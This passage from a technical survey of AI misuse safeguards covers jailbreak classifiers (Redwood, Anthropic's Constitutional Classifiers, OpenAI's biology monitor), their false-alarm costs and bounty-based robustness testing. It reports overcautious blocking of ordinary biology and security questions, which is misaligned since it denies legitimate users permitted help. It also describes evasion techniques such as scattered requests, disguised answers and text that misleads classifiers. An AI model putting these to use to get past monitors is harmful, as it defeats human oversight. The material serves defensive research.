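These classifiers covered broad categories of harm. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tried to make the problem as easy as possible by forbidding only help with making a bomb. An answer counted as a failure only if it added enough accurate detail for a middle-school student to build a lethal device. The researchers judged the answers themselves, because a defense that used the same automatic judge as a filter would always get a perfect score.

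Every defence they tested failed against at least one attack. An innocently framed question drew dangerous answers from every safety-trained model at least 20% of the time. The team also trained three versions of GPT-3.5 to refuse, using 3,725 known attacks. An automated attacker had drawn 338 suspicious answers from the original model, but it got only one from the three retrained versions, and that was a false alarm. The training protected them against attacks like those in the data, but the innocently framed question was a different kind of attack and still worked on all three, between 10% and 60% of the time.

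For classifiers, the team calculated what share of ordinary requests a system would have to refuse to catch every successful attack, and counted more than 5% as a failure. All five existing classifiers failed against at least one attack. The one built on GPT-4o, the most capable model, withstood the other attacks the team tried on it but failed completely when the answer contained text designed to mislead the classifier, because its ability to follow instructions made it vulnerable to such text.

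The team's own design was a transcript classifier, which reads the question and answer together. A prompted GPT-4o works through a checklist, and a separate program blocks the exchange if GPT-4o flags any item or its reasoning departs from the expected format. In a public challenge, people found six successful attacks in more than 3,000 attempts, and the team used what it learned to improve the prompt. But one of 321 previously published jailbreaks still beat the classifier consistently. The classifier had no adjustable threshold, so the team could not make it stricter. The five existing classifiers had all caught that jailbreak, and most of them were fine-tuned, so Wang and colleagues suggested fine-tuning theirs too. They compared their project with Redwood's, which had also aimed for a system that never failed and fallen short.

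### Rules that generate their own examples

Mrinank Sharma, Jesse Mu and Ethan Perez, who co-wrote that study, also worked on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are fine-tuned. The project aimed to stop universal jailbreaks that would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This goal was less absolute than Redwood's standard, which would have counted a single leaked answer as a failure. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert would need detailed and reliable answers to many questions to make such a weapon. A strategy that works nearly every time is therefore far more dangerous than a single leaked answer.

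The process starts with a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The chemical-weapons version forbids help with obtaining, producing or weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. The list of permitted content is much longer and includes the chemistry of cooking, batteries and school laboratories. It also includes requests for help with phishing and counterfeiting, because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical-weapons content.

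The permitted list improves security as well as convenience. Adding examples generated from it made the classifiers more than 40% more robust in Anthropic's tests. The team sets each threshold to keep false alarms below a limit, so a classifier that can't tell school chemistry from weapons chemistry needs a looser threshold, which lets more attacks through.

Other developers have adopted the idea. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an openly available input classifier, also argues for writing down both what is allowed and what is not. A category such as cyber abuse covers legitimate defensive work as well as crime, so its name alone is not enough to determine which requests a classifier should flag.

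To turn the constitution into training data, Anthropic uses a language model it trained to be helpful but not to refuse. This model writes prompts for each category, followed by harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any accidental refusals. Anthropic then creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing the originals, changing the surrounding instructions and applying known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. Each new version keeps the original's label because its meaning is supposed to stay the same.

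That assumption can fail. Most of Redwood's paraphrased attacks did not describe an injury. Synthetic labels helped Anthropic, perhaps because it had better models than OpenAI had in 2022. Even so, Sharma and colleagues warn that poor examples can make a classifier worse. They advise developers to check that each generated attack gets a harmful answer from an unrestricted model.

For its prototype, Anthropic also gave the unrestricted model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and asked it to write new attacks, including long prompts and conversations with several turns. Training on these attacks improved the classifiers. But Anthropic left them out of the training data for its later chemical-weapons classifiers, because the supposedly harmless examples from the same process were too close to the forbidden categories. It still trained those classifiers on synthetic examples to which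 it had automatically applied known jailbreak techniques.

The final ingredient is a large pool of ordinary, harmless prompts and answers. Anthropic collected these from contractors, not from its users' conversations.

### Scoring an answer before it is finished

The input classifier is a language model that reads the conversation inside a fixed template and predicts whether the next words will label it harmful. In Anthropic's tests, this method worked better than a separate scoring layer for both inputs and outputs. The output classifier uses a scoring layer anyway, because chatbots display their answers as they generate them and the layer can update its score after every token (word-piece) with little compute.

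The chemical-weapons classifiers start from a model that has had no training as an assistant. Classifiers built from models already trained to be harmless did worse, probably because those models had also learned a broader definition of harm than the constitution's. For example, a model that treats all talk of explosives as dangerous has to unlearn this before it can single out discussion of chemical weapons.

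The output classifier has to judge an answer from its beginning. Let y be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let T be its length in tokens. After the first k tokens, the classifier estimates the probability p_k that the complete answer is harmful. Training minimises

λN + the sum of B(y, p_k) for k from 1 to T, with B(y, p) = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

The term B is small when the estimate is close to the correct label and very large when the classifier is confident and wrong. N is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which helps prevent overfitting, and λ sets its weight. Because the sum compares the estimate at every prefix with the label of the whole answer, the classifier learns to predict that label before the answer is complete.

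The simplest estimate is p_k = σ(z_k), where z_k is the raw score at token k and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. But a block can't be undone. If the score crosses the threshold at the tenth token, the system stops the answer there, and reassuring text later on makes no difference. Anthropic therefore uses the highest score so far:

p_k = max over j ≤ k of σ(z_j).

Suppose a harmless answer has 100 tokens and the classifier briefly gives a score of 0.9 at the tenth. With the simple estimate, this mistake adds about 2.3 to the loss. With the maximum, the estimate stays at 0.9 or above for the remaining 90 tokens, so the mistake adds about 210. This trains the classifier to raise its score only when the whole answer is very likely to be harmful.

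Using the maximum can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token affects how the model adjusts. The team therefore starts with the simple estimate and gradually shifts to the maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

A classifier could recognise a harmful answer too late. To check this, the team collected 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. If the output classifier blocked an answer, they cut it off at the point where the classifier would have stopped it. Only 117 of these shortened answers were already harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts.

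*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem with training on prefixes. If two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, the loss pushes the score for that paragraph towards 0.5. Using the maximum does not remove this pressure, because the early tokens still carry the label of the whole answer. Anthropic's linear probes are classifiers that read the guarded model's activations and need very little compute. Anthropic now trains them with a loss that gives most weight to the tokens where harm seems most likely, so a probe can give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty.

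### What each part contributed

Anthropic measured how much each safeguard contributed, using a random tenth of the prompts that attackers had written for its bounty programme. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unrestricted model's. About 16% of attacks succeeded against a model with no safety training, and about 14% against one with it. Adding an input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%.

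The starting rate is surprisingly low. Sharma and colleagues think this is because the attackers had often changed their questions so much to get past the safeguards that even an unrestricted model no longer gave the information they wanted. The safeguards can still be compared, since all of them faced the same prompts. Safety training made little difference, and the prototype classifiers stopped about 96% of the attacks that got past it, but they also blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version stopped even more of these attacks while blocking far less ordinary traffic, though the attackers had not been trying to beat that version.

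The later test on chemical-weapons questions used the improved training method. Adding the two classifiers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. The 5,681 attempts used techniques that were absent from the training data, and no single technique got answers to all ten questions. The classifiers, which Anthropic built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, also did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to act as a classifier, even when the prompt included 32 worked examples.

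The result is better evidence for the input classifier than for the output classifier, which did better on the held-out attacks than on familiar ones. The team gives two likely reasons. The held-out attacks changed the prompts, so the answers were not necessarily unlike those in the output classifier's training data. Many of these attacks also made the guarded model write worse answers, which may have looked more suspicious.

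Larger classifiers were more robust. Anthropic trained versions in five sizes on the same data, and detection improved consistently with size at a fixed false positive rate. Larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. More training data helped too, as did a wider range of transformations in general. These results fit Redwood's explanation of why its own classifier fell short.

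### Reading the answer together with the question

In the 2025 design, one classifier read only the prompt and the other read only the answer. Further testing by Anthropic exposed two weaknesses. An attacker could scatter a forbidden request through harmless-looking material so that the input classifier did not recognise it. The attacker could also have the model answer in terms that seemed innocent without the prompt.

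Such disguises also make the model less accurate. Two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised answers lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The attacker may therefore get a poor answer even when the jailbreak works. But the difference between the two figures suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less, so Anthropic didn't want to rely on this effect.

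Its solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then reads the answer alongside it as the model writes. A disguised answer is easier to recognise next to the instructions that set up the disguise. A scattered request also tends to become visible once the model starts combining its parts. The team's existing input classifiers worked well in this role, so it needed no new training method.

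Cunningham and colleagues then had people attack both designs with eight weapons-related questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries to the older design and two in about 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, roughly half the rate per query.

These numbers are small. If both designs had been equally vulnerable and each discovery independent, chance alone would have put two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The exchange classifier also checked answers with a Haiku-sized model, whereas the older design used a smaller one, so some of the improvement may have come from size. Dinan and colleagues' experiment is cleaner evidence that context helps, because they tested the same type of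 classifier with and without the conversation.

Exchange classifiers can also be beaten. Anthropic later built a version that uses less compute by sending only suspicious exchanges to its larger classifier. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for this version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### The injury filter and the constitutional classifiers

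Redwood's filter scored the prompt and completion together from the start, so Anthropic's 2026 design is closer to Redwood's in this respect than its 2025 design was. The table compares the other main parts of the two companies' systems, using Anthropic's 2025 design.

| Part | Redwood's injury filter | Constitutional Classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | People read and labelled each snippet | A model wrote each example to fit a category in the constitution, which supplied the label |
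| Size of model | 304 million parameters | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the prototype, later the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Source of attacks | Contractors, with and without a rewriting tool, and GPT-3 paraphrases | Known jailbreaks applied automatically, plus attacks written by a model for the prototype |
| Speed of retraining | Each training run took 12 hours, but labelling and writing attacks took months | The team could respond to new weaknesses quickly, without collecting data by hand |

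Waiting for people, rather than computing, slowed Redwood down. Anthropic still needs people to write the constitution, find weaknesses and decide what to change, but models can then produce the new examples.

Redwood began with text and needed someone to decide whether it described an injury. Anthropic instead begins with a label and asks a model to write text that fits it, so it does not need a perfect judge to grade each example afterwards. However, the text may not fit the label, as happened with the supposedly harmless examples that Anthropic had to leave out.

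Human labels had a similar problem on adversarial snippets, which mattered most. Redwood's labellers disagreed with one another on 10.2% of these, compared with about 0.4% of ordinary test snippets.

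## False alarms, thresholds and running costs

Redwood and Anthropic each decided how much damage to ordinary use they would accept, then chose the strictest threshold within that limit. But a false alarm was far less disruptive for Redwood, because its generator could write another draft. The classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless drafts, so the generator needed an average of 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.33, drafts per sentence, which took about a third more computation.

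An assistant can't get around a false alarm by writing a new answer. Someone who asks how vaccines work needs that particular information. If the input classifier blocks the question, a new answer won't change the question. If the output classifier blocks the answer, any other correct answer will contain much the same facts and will probably get a similar score.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an assistant handles a million exchanges, ten of them harmful. A classifier with a false positive rate of 25% would block about 250,000 harmless exchanges, and at a rate of 0.05% it would block about 500. Even if it caught all ten harmful exchanges at the lower rate, only 10 of the roughly 510 it blocked, or about 2%, would be harmful.

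In general, if π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, n the false negative rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of blocked exchanges that are harmful = π(1 − n) / [π(1 − n) + (1 − π)f].

The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one in 100,000, for half of the blocked exchanges in this example to be harmful. The figure of ten is illustrative, but serious requests for help with weapons are probably very rare. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, the share of ordinary traffic that a system refuses is a good estimate of its false positive rate.

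### Anthropic's refusal rates

Sharma and colleagues' 2025 prototype had a 44% refusal rate, which they acknowledge was impractical. Their improved classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. Both versions used a constitution covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the two rates are reasonably comparable.

The paper's headline figure of 0.38% comes from a different set of classifiers, whose constitution covered only chemical weapons. It measures the increase over what Claude 3.5 Sonnet already refused, which was 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations. These classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

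The team tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the false positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points in multi-turn conversations and could not exceed 5% in single-turn ones. On OR-Bench, a test of needless refusals, the rate could rise by at most 5 percentage points.

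The system that Cunningham and colleagues described in 2026 flagged 0.05% of traffic while scoring real conversations in a month-long trial. They compare this with the earlier 0.38%, but the new system covers all four kinds of weapon and its figure is a total. Their own version of the older design, which refused 0.073%, is a better baseline. The table gives their figures for each stage of development, with the older design's computation set at 100.

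| System | Relative computing cost | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system refuses slightly more often than the two before it, so its main advantage is its lower running cost. But the systems guarded different Claude models, and such small differences may reflect changes in traffic.

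### Screening first, checking later

The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the older pair, because a larger model had to check every answer. Anthropic reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage, because each one leads to a closer check instead of a refusal.

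If screening costs c₁ per exchange, the closer check costs c₂, and a share e of exchanges receives it, the average cost is

c₁ + e × c₂.

Anthropic's first cascade cost 5.4 times less to run than the exchange classifier, although much of the saving came from using a newer and better-optimised model for the closer check. The screening model cost about a third as much to run as that model and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. Screening therefore accounted for about 77% of the total cost, so any further large saving had to come from there.

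A linear probe makes screening almost free because it reuses work that the guarded model has already done. The model computes activations for every token it reads or writes, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them:

p_t = σ(w · ψ_t + b).

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t from every layer of the model, and w contains a weight for each. The constant b shifts the total, and σ again converts it to a probability. Training adjusts only w and b. For Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

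One odd token can produce a misleadingly high score, so the probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens. During training it uses a window of 16 tokens. In deployment it keeps a running average, which requires storing only one number.

The team tested a probe on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work was not used to train it. The probe stopped nearly as many attacks as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

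In the final system, the probe watches every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the Haiku classifier. The system then combines the two raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Out of a million exchanges, about 55,000 get the closer check and about 500 end in a refusal. The combined score therefore clears about 99% of the exchanges that the probe flagged.

This design cut the computation required from 150% to 3.5% of what the older classifiers used, and attackers did not find serious weaknesses any more often than before. If those older classifiers added about as much computation as the 2025 chemical-weapons version, the final system would add less than 1% to the chatbot's own computation. The risk is that an attack the probe misses never reaches the better classifier.

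### OpenAI's biology monitor

OpenAI also screens first and checks later, but its screening classifier looks for a subject instead of an attack. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that could browse the web and carry out tasks, describes a fast classifier that decides whether a piece of text concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model decides whether the text falls into one of three categories:

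- help with biological weapons that is unlikely to have any legitimate use;
- high-risk dual-use biology, meaning practical help with designing, altering, growing or spreading an organism that can reproduce, whether for a vaccine or a weapon;
- low-risk dual-use biology, such as general scientific explanations.

The monitor checks users' messages, the agent's final answers and its calls to outside tools. Recognising a subject is probably easier than recognising a disguised attack, but screening by subject sends even a pupil's biology homework to the expensive model.

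OpenAI reports recall, the share of relevant content that a classifier flags, and precision, the share of flagged content that is relevant. It set the subject classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. In testing, the classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. About a quarter of what it flagged was not biology, but these false alarms only used extra computation.

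The reasoning model's mistakes matter more because it decides what the user sees. On a hard test, its recall was 83.8% and its precision 64.7%, so about a third of its flags were wrong. The test consisted of borderline questions and jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version, so these figures are a poor guide to performance on ordinary traffic. OpenAI chose to catch more dangerous content even though this lowers precision, and acknowledges that the monitor will sometimes block safe uses.

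### Alternatives to a flat refusal

Developers can also reduce how much each false alarm hinders the user. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI argues that choosing only between answering and refusing works poorly for biology and cybersecurity, because a general answer may be safe where a detailed one would be dangerous. It trained GPT-5 to give safe completions, which are as helpful as the safety rules allow. A user with an innocent but sensitive question may then get a general explanation instead of a refusal. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor and also refuses fewer harmless ones.

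Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When the model's biology classifier fires, the system sends the request to a less capable Claude model. This is the closest an assistant comes to Redwood's second draft, although the user gets a weaker model's answer.

### Scientists and security researchers who get blocked

A classifier can have a low overall false-alarm rate but still refuse many harmless questions in one field. Suppose 1% of exchanges concern biology or chemistry, and every false alarm occurs in those exchanges. An overall rate of 0.05% then means the classifier blocks about 5% of harmless questions in those subjects. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' effect on refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

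Fable 5 was an extreme case. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched it with almost all biology queries blocked. The alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months while the company refined its classifiers. An anonymous test from before the August update, seconds0.pages.dev's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave the model 15 multiple-choice exam questions in each of eight subjects. The safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 questions:

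| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security, mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered all 120 questions. The samples are small, but the results fit Anthropic's account of the launch.

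*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier after rewriting its constitution to allow more harmless uses. In the company's tests, this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic did not give the number of fallbacks before or after, so it is unclear how many harmless questions the classifier still diverts.

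Some of the remaining blocks are deliberate. As a safety margin, Anthropic blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, because attackers can present dangerous tasks as ordinary research. It also diverts all requests it considers dual-use, including those on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and concedes that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research. A more accurate classifier would still divert a virologist's dual-use requests, because Anthropic's rules require it.

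Researchers also complained about Anthropic's other models. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a week in which Claude Opus refused test questions about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. In September, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to research a method of breaking open the human cells in patients' samples, which helps laboratories study the microbes in those samples. Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist scored the best open-weight answers at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%. This was only one question with one judge, but it shows that researchers blocked by one model may simply switch to another.

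Security researchers have a similar problem because finding a weakness is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it. In *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force complains that Fable refused anything remotely connected with security, even reading a blog post. In *The safety penalty* (2026), a post on the blog of Cisco's security group Talos, Bianco argues that restrictive models slow down teams responding to live attacks, while attackers face no such limits.

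InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the views of several specialists. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, says it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. Others complain that the same request may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next, even after a company has verified the person asking. Chris Thompson, head of the company RemoteThreat, says such policies push law-abiding researchers towards Chinese open-weight models.

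Companies were also under pressure to tighten their safeguards. In June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable and a more powerful related model, Mythos. According to OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*, the controls were partly a response to a report that people could bypass the models' safeguards. Security expert Katie Moussouris replied that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

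A classifier that reads only the text can't tell a defender from an attacker who writes the same request, so companies also check who is asking. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. The lowest covers defensive work such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities, while developing exploits requires a higher one. Anthropic says individual applicants, including independent researchers, can get only the lowest tier. The company has a similar programme for life scientists, and OpenAI has one for security specialists.

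Verification also burdens users. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for security problems in a product he was building. Claude Code found one, but the safeguards stopped it before it finished fixing it. He objects to having to hand over an identity document, give up privacy terms on data retention and wait several working days for a decision that might go against him. SC Media reports complaints that Claude failed to recognise exemptions that Anthropic had already approved.

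We can't tell from these accounts how often false alarms occur, because people who get an answer rarely write about it. SC Media counts just over 30 complaints about Claude Code on the software site GitHub in April 2026, very few for a widely used product. But the accounts do show that the blocks fall heavily on people with legitimate reasons to ask.

The engineer also argues that criminals can avoid the safeguards by using open-weight models. Anthropic answers that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities not available anywhere else. If so, blocking its most advanced help with virology could prevent harm even though other models are freely available. That argument is much weaker for routine questions that open-weight models already answer well.

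## Measuring how hard a safeguard is to break

Developers can estimate false alarms from ordinary traffic, but missed attacks are harder to count. If a safeguard works well, testers may label 100,000 examples and find only a few failures, too few to estimate the true failure rate well.

On the final test of Redwood's injury filter, which used about 100,000 snippets, the best classifiers missed two injuries and the worst missed three. The 95% confidence intervals for the long-run average number of misses on a test of that size are 0.2 to 7.2 for a count of two and 0.6 to 8.8 for a count of three, so the test can't rank the classifiers. If Redwood had built a new version that missed half as many injuries, it would have needed about 70 misses across the two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, which means labelling roughly two million snippets.

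A clean record has limits too. If n independent trials produce no failures, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Showing that a system fails less than once in a million trials therefore takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure. The labels also have to be accurate enough. Redwood's labellers disagreed on about 0.4% of ordinary snippets, which is 4,000 times the failure rate in this example.

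Even three million clean trials would say little about an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random.

### Timing the attacker

Ziegler and colleagues therefore also measured how long people needed to find a failure. They divided the total time contractors spent attacking a classifier, including on failed attacks, by the number of successful attacks. Contractors succeeded often enough to give a fairly precise average (24 to 29 minutes for the final classifier, at 95% confidence), so a doubling from 13 to 26 minutes was detectable between two classifiers that were indistinguishable on the random test.

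To compare the classifiers fairly, the team had contractors spend about the same amount of time attacking each one. Collecting the same number of attacks on each could have distorted the result if some contractors were better against particular classifiers. Each contractor also attacked a single classifier for a whole day, which gave them a chance to learn its weaknesses.

The rule for clean trials also applies to hours of attack. If attackers spend H hours without a success, and successes arrive at a steady average rate, the average time per success is probably at least H/3. This assumes every hour is equally productive, no matter who is attacking.

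### Anthropic's first bounty and the public test

Anthropic measured attacker time against a much harder target in its first bounty programme for Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000 per report.

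The team estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. It calibrated the estimate against participants' self-reported hours, which may have been too high. The estimate amounts to about 26 hours per active participant.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even though an answer counted if it had half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Nine contained answers to more than six. If all hours were equally productive, the low estimate of 3,242 hours would imply an average of at least 1,080 hours per universal jailbreak. But this prototype refused too many ordinary requests to be fit for release.

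One report did seem to contain answers to all the questions. Anthropic traced this to a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, and did not count it as a failure of the classifiers. That is reasonable in a test of classifiers, but a user would still have received the text. Cunningham and colleagues later concluded that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks, so testers need to attack the whole system.

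In February 2025, Anthropic followed the bounty with a public test in which anyone could try to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to the company's announcement of the results, participants sent more than 300,000 messages over an estimated 3,700 hours. Four people got the model to answer all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

### What counts as a success

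A language model graded the answers in the first bounty, awarding points for matches with a checklist of the information that an unrestricted model usually gave. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited this grader. Some participants reworded a question until it was close to a harmless one, and others elicited very long answers that earned points through their length. Many of these answers were probably much less useful to a weapon-maker than their scores indicated. The grader could also miss dangerous information.

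The payment rules also affected the results. Participants earned the full reward for an answer with half the detail of an unrestricted model's answer. Sharma and colleagues also report that no submission matched the unrestricted model's full detail on more than five questions, but participants were not paid extra for going beyond half.

The result also depends on which questions are asked. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest, so a different ten questions could have made the same classifiers look much stronger or weaker. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

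Developers and outsiders may also disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5. Anthropic said the rest contained only general information that was already public.

Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily attackers could find it. The total determines a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is level 0 regardless of the other criteria.

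Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew about it would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score 0, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. A severity rating therefore depends on what other tools can do at the time, while hours of effort measure only how hard the jailbreak was to find.

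### Vulnerabilities per thousand queries

For its later bounties, Anthropic switched to counting serious vulnerabilities (attacks that got answers to more than five of the eight questions) per thousand queries, because some systems had received far more attacks than others. The table shows Cunningham and colleagues' results, with a 95% confidence interval calculated from each count.

| System | Queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval for the rate |
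|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The final system's rate is a little over a quarter of the first one's, but it is based on a single discovery. If the two systems had been equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the final one would have occurred about 15% of the time. The intervals also account only for chance, not for the changes in rules between campaigns.

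For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and raised the top reward to $35,000. It paid more for universal jailbreaks than for attacks that answered fewer questions, and gave a bonus for more detailed answers. Participants also got sample questions with their grading checklists, which should have made their attacks more effective. But their queries no longer used up a limited supply of credits. If that led people to send more queries for each idea they tried, the rate would have fallen without any improvement in security.

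The same study shows that the measured effort depends heavily on whose time the testers count. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total attacking the final system and found one serious vulnerability, but the person who found it reported spending only 30 hours. Redwood's method includes unsuccessful work, so it would give an average of 1,736 hours per success. That figure is a better guide to the effort a whole crowd would need, while the 30-hour figure is a better guide to how soon a skilled individual might succeed.

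Cunningham and colleagues point out that the quickest discovery took longer for the final system than for any other. This is weak evidence, because the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually take less time than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally secure. The researchers acknowledge that such measures depend heavily on the amount of testing, and treat the rate per query as the main result.

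### Expert hours in government tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reports how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes on the first system and more than seven hours on the second. AISI credits the increase to extra layers of protection, including Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's training of models to reason about safety rules.

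The two times measure somewhat different work. The experts broke the first system with an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes cover finding and applying it, but not inventing it. For the second system, they had to develop a new attack. The comparison still shows progress, since the newer system resisted the public attacks. But AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

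Xander Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. A system can therefore do very well in its developer's biology tests while people online easily get it to say other harmful things.

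AISI attributes most of these differences to how much each company invests in its safeguards. Among the models in a public contest AISI ran with Gray Swan, scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks.

Davies says that whenever defenders made progress, AISI's attackers also developed more sophisticated methods. A system that takes seven hours to break today may therefore be more secure than one that took seven hours a year ago.

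The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI more recently took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The earlier seven-hour result concerned biology, so the two figures do not show that progress has stalled.

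Anthropic reports that AISI, the US government, private organisations and its own staff attacked Claude Fable 5's safeguards for a total of thousands of hours before release, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic does not break down the hours, so readers cannot compare them with AISI's earlier times.

AISI may also have less opportunity to produce such figures. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release. AISI could still find weaknesses later, but not in time for Anthropic to fix them before launch.

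### Weak attackers flatter a defence

All these measures depend on the people attacking the safeguard as well as on the safeguard itself. Ziegler and colleagues found far more blatant failures than Redwood's contractors had with the same tool. Anthropic's bounty participants never found an attack that made the two-classifier cascade answer every question in as much detail as an unrestricted model, but experts outside the bounty beat that system.

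The same thing happened in prompt injection, where Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat twelve defences that had held up against fixed lists.

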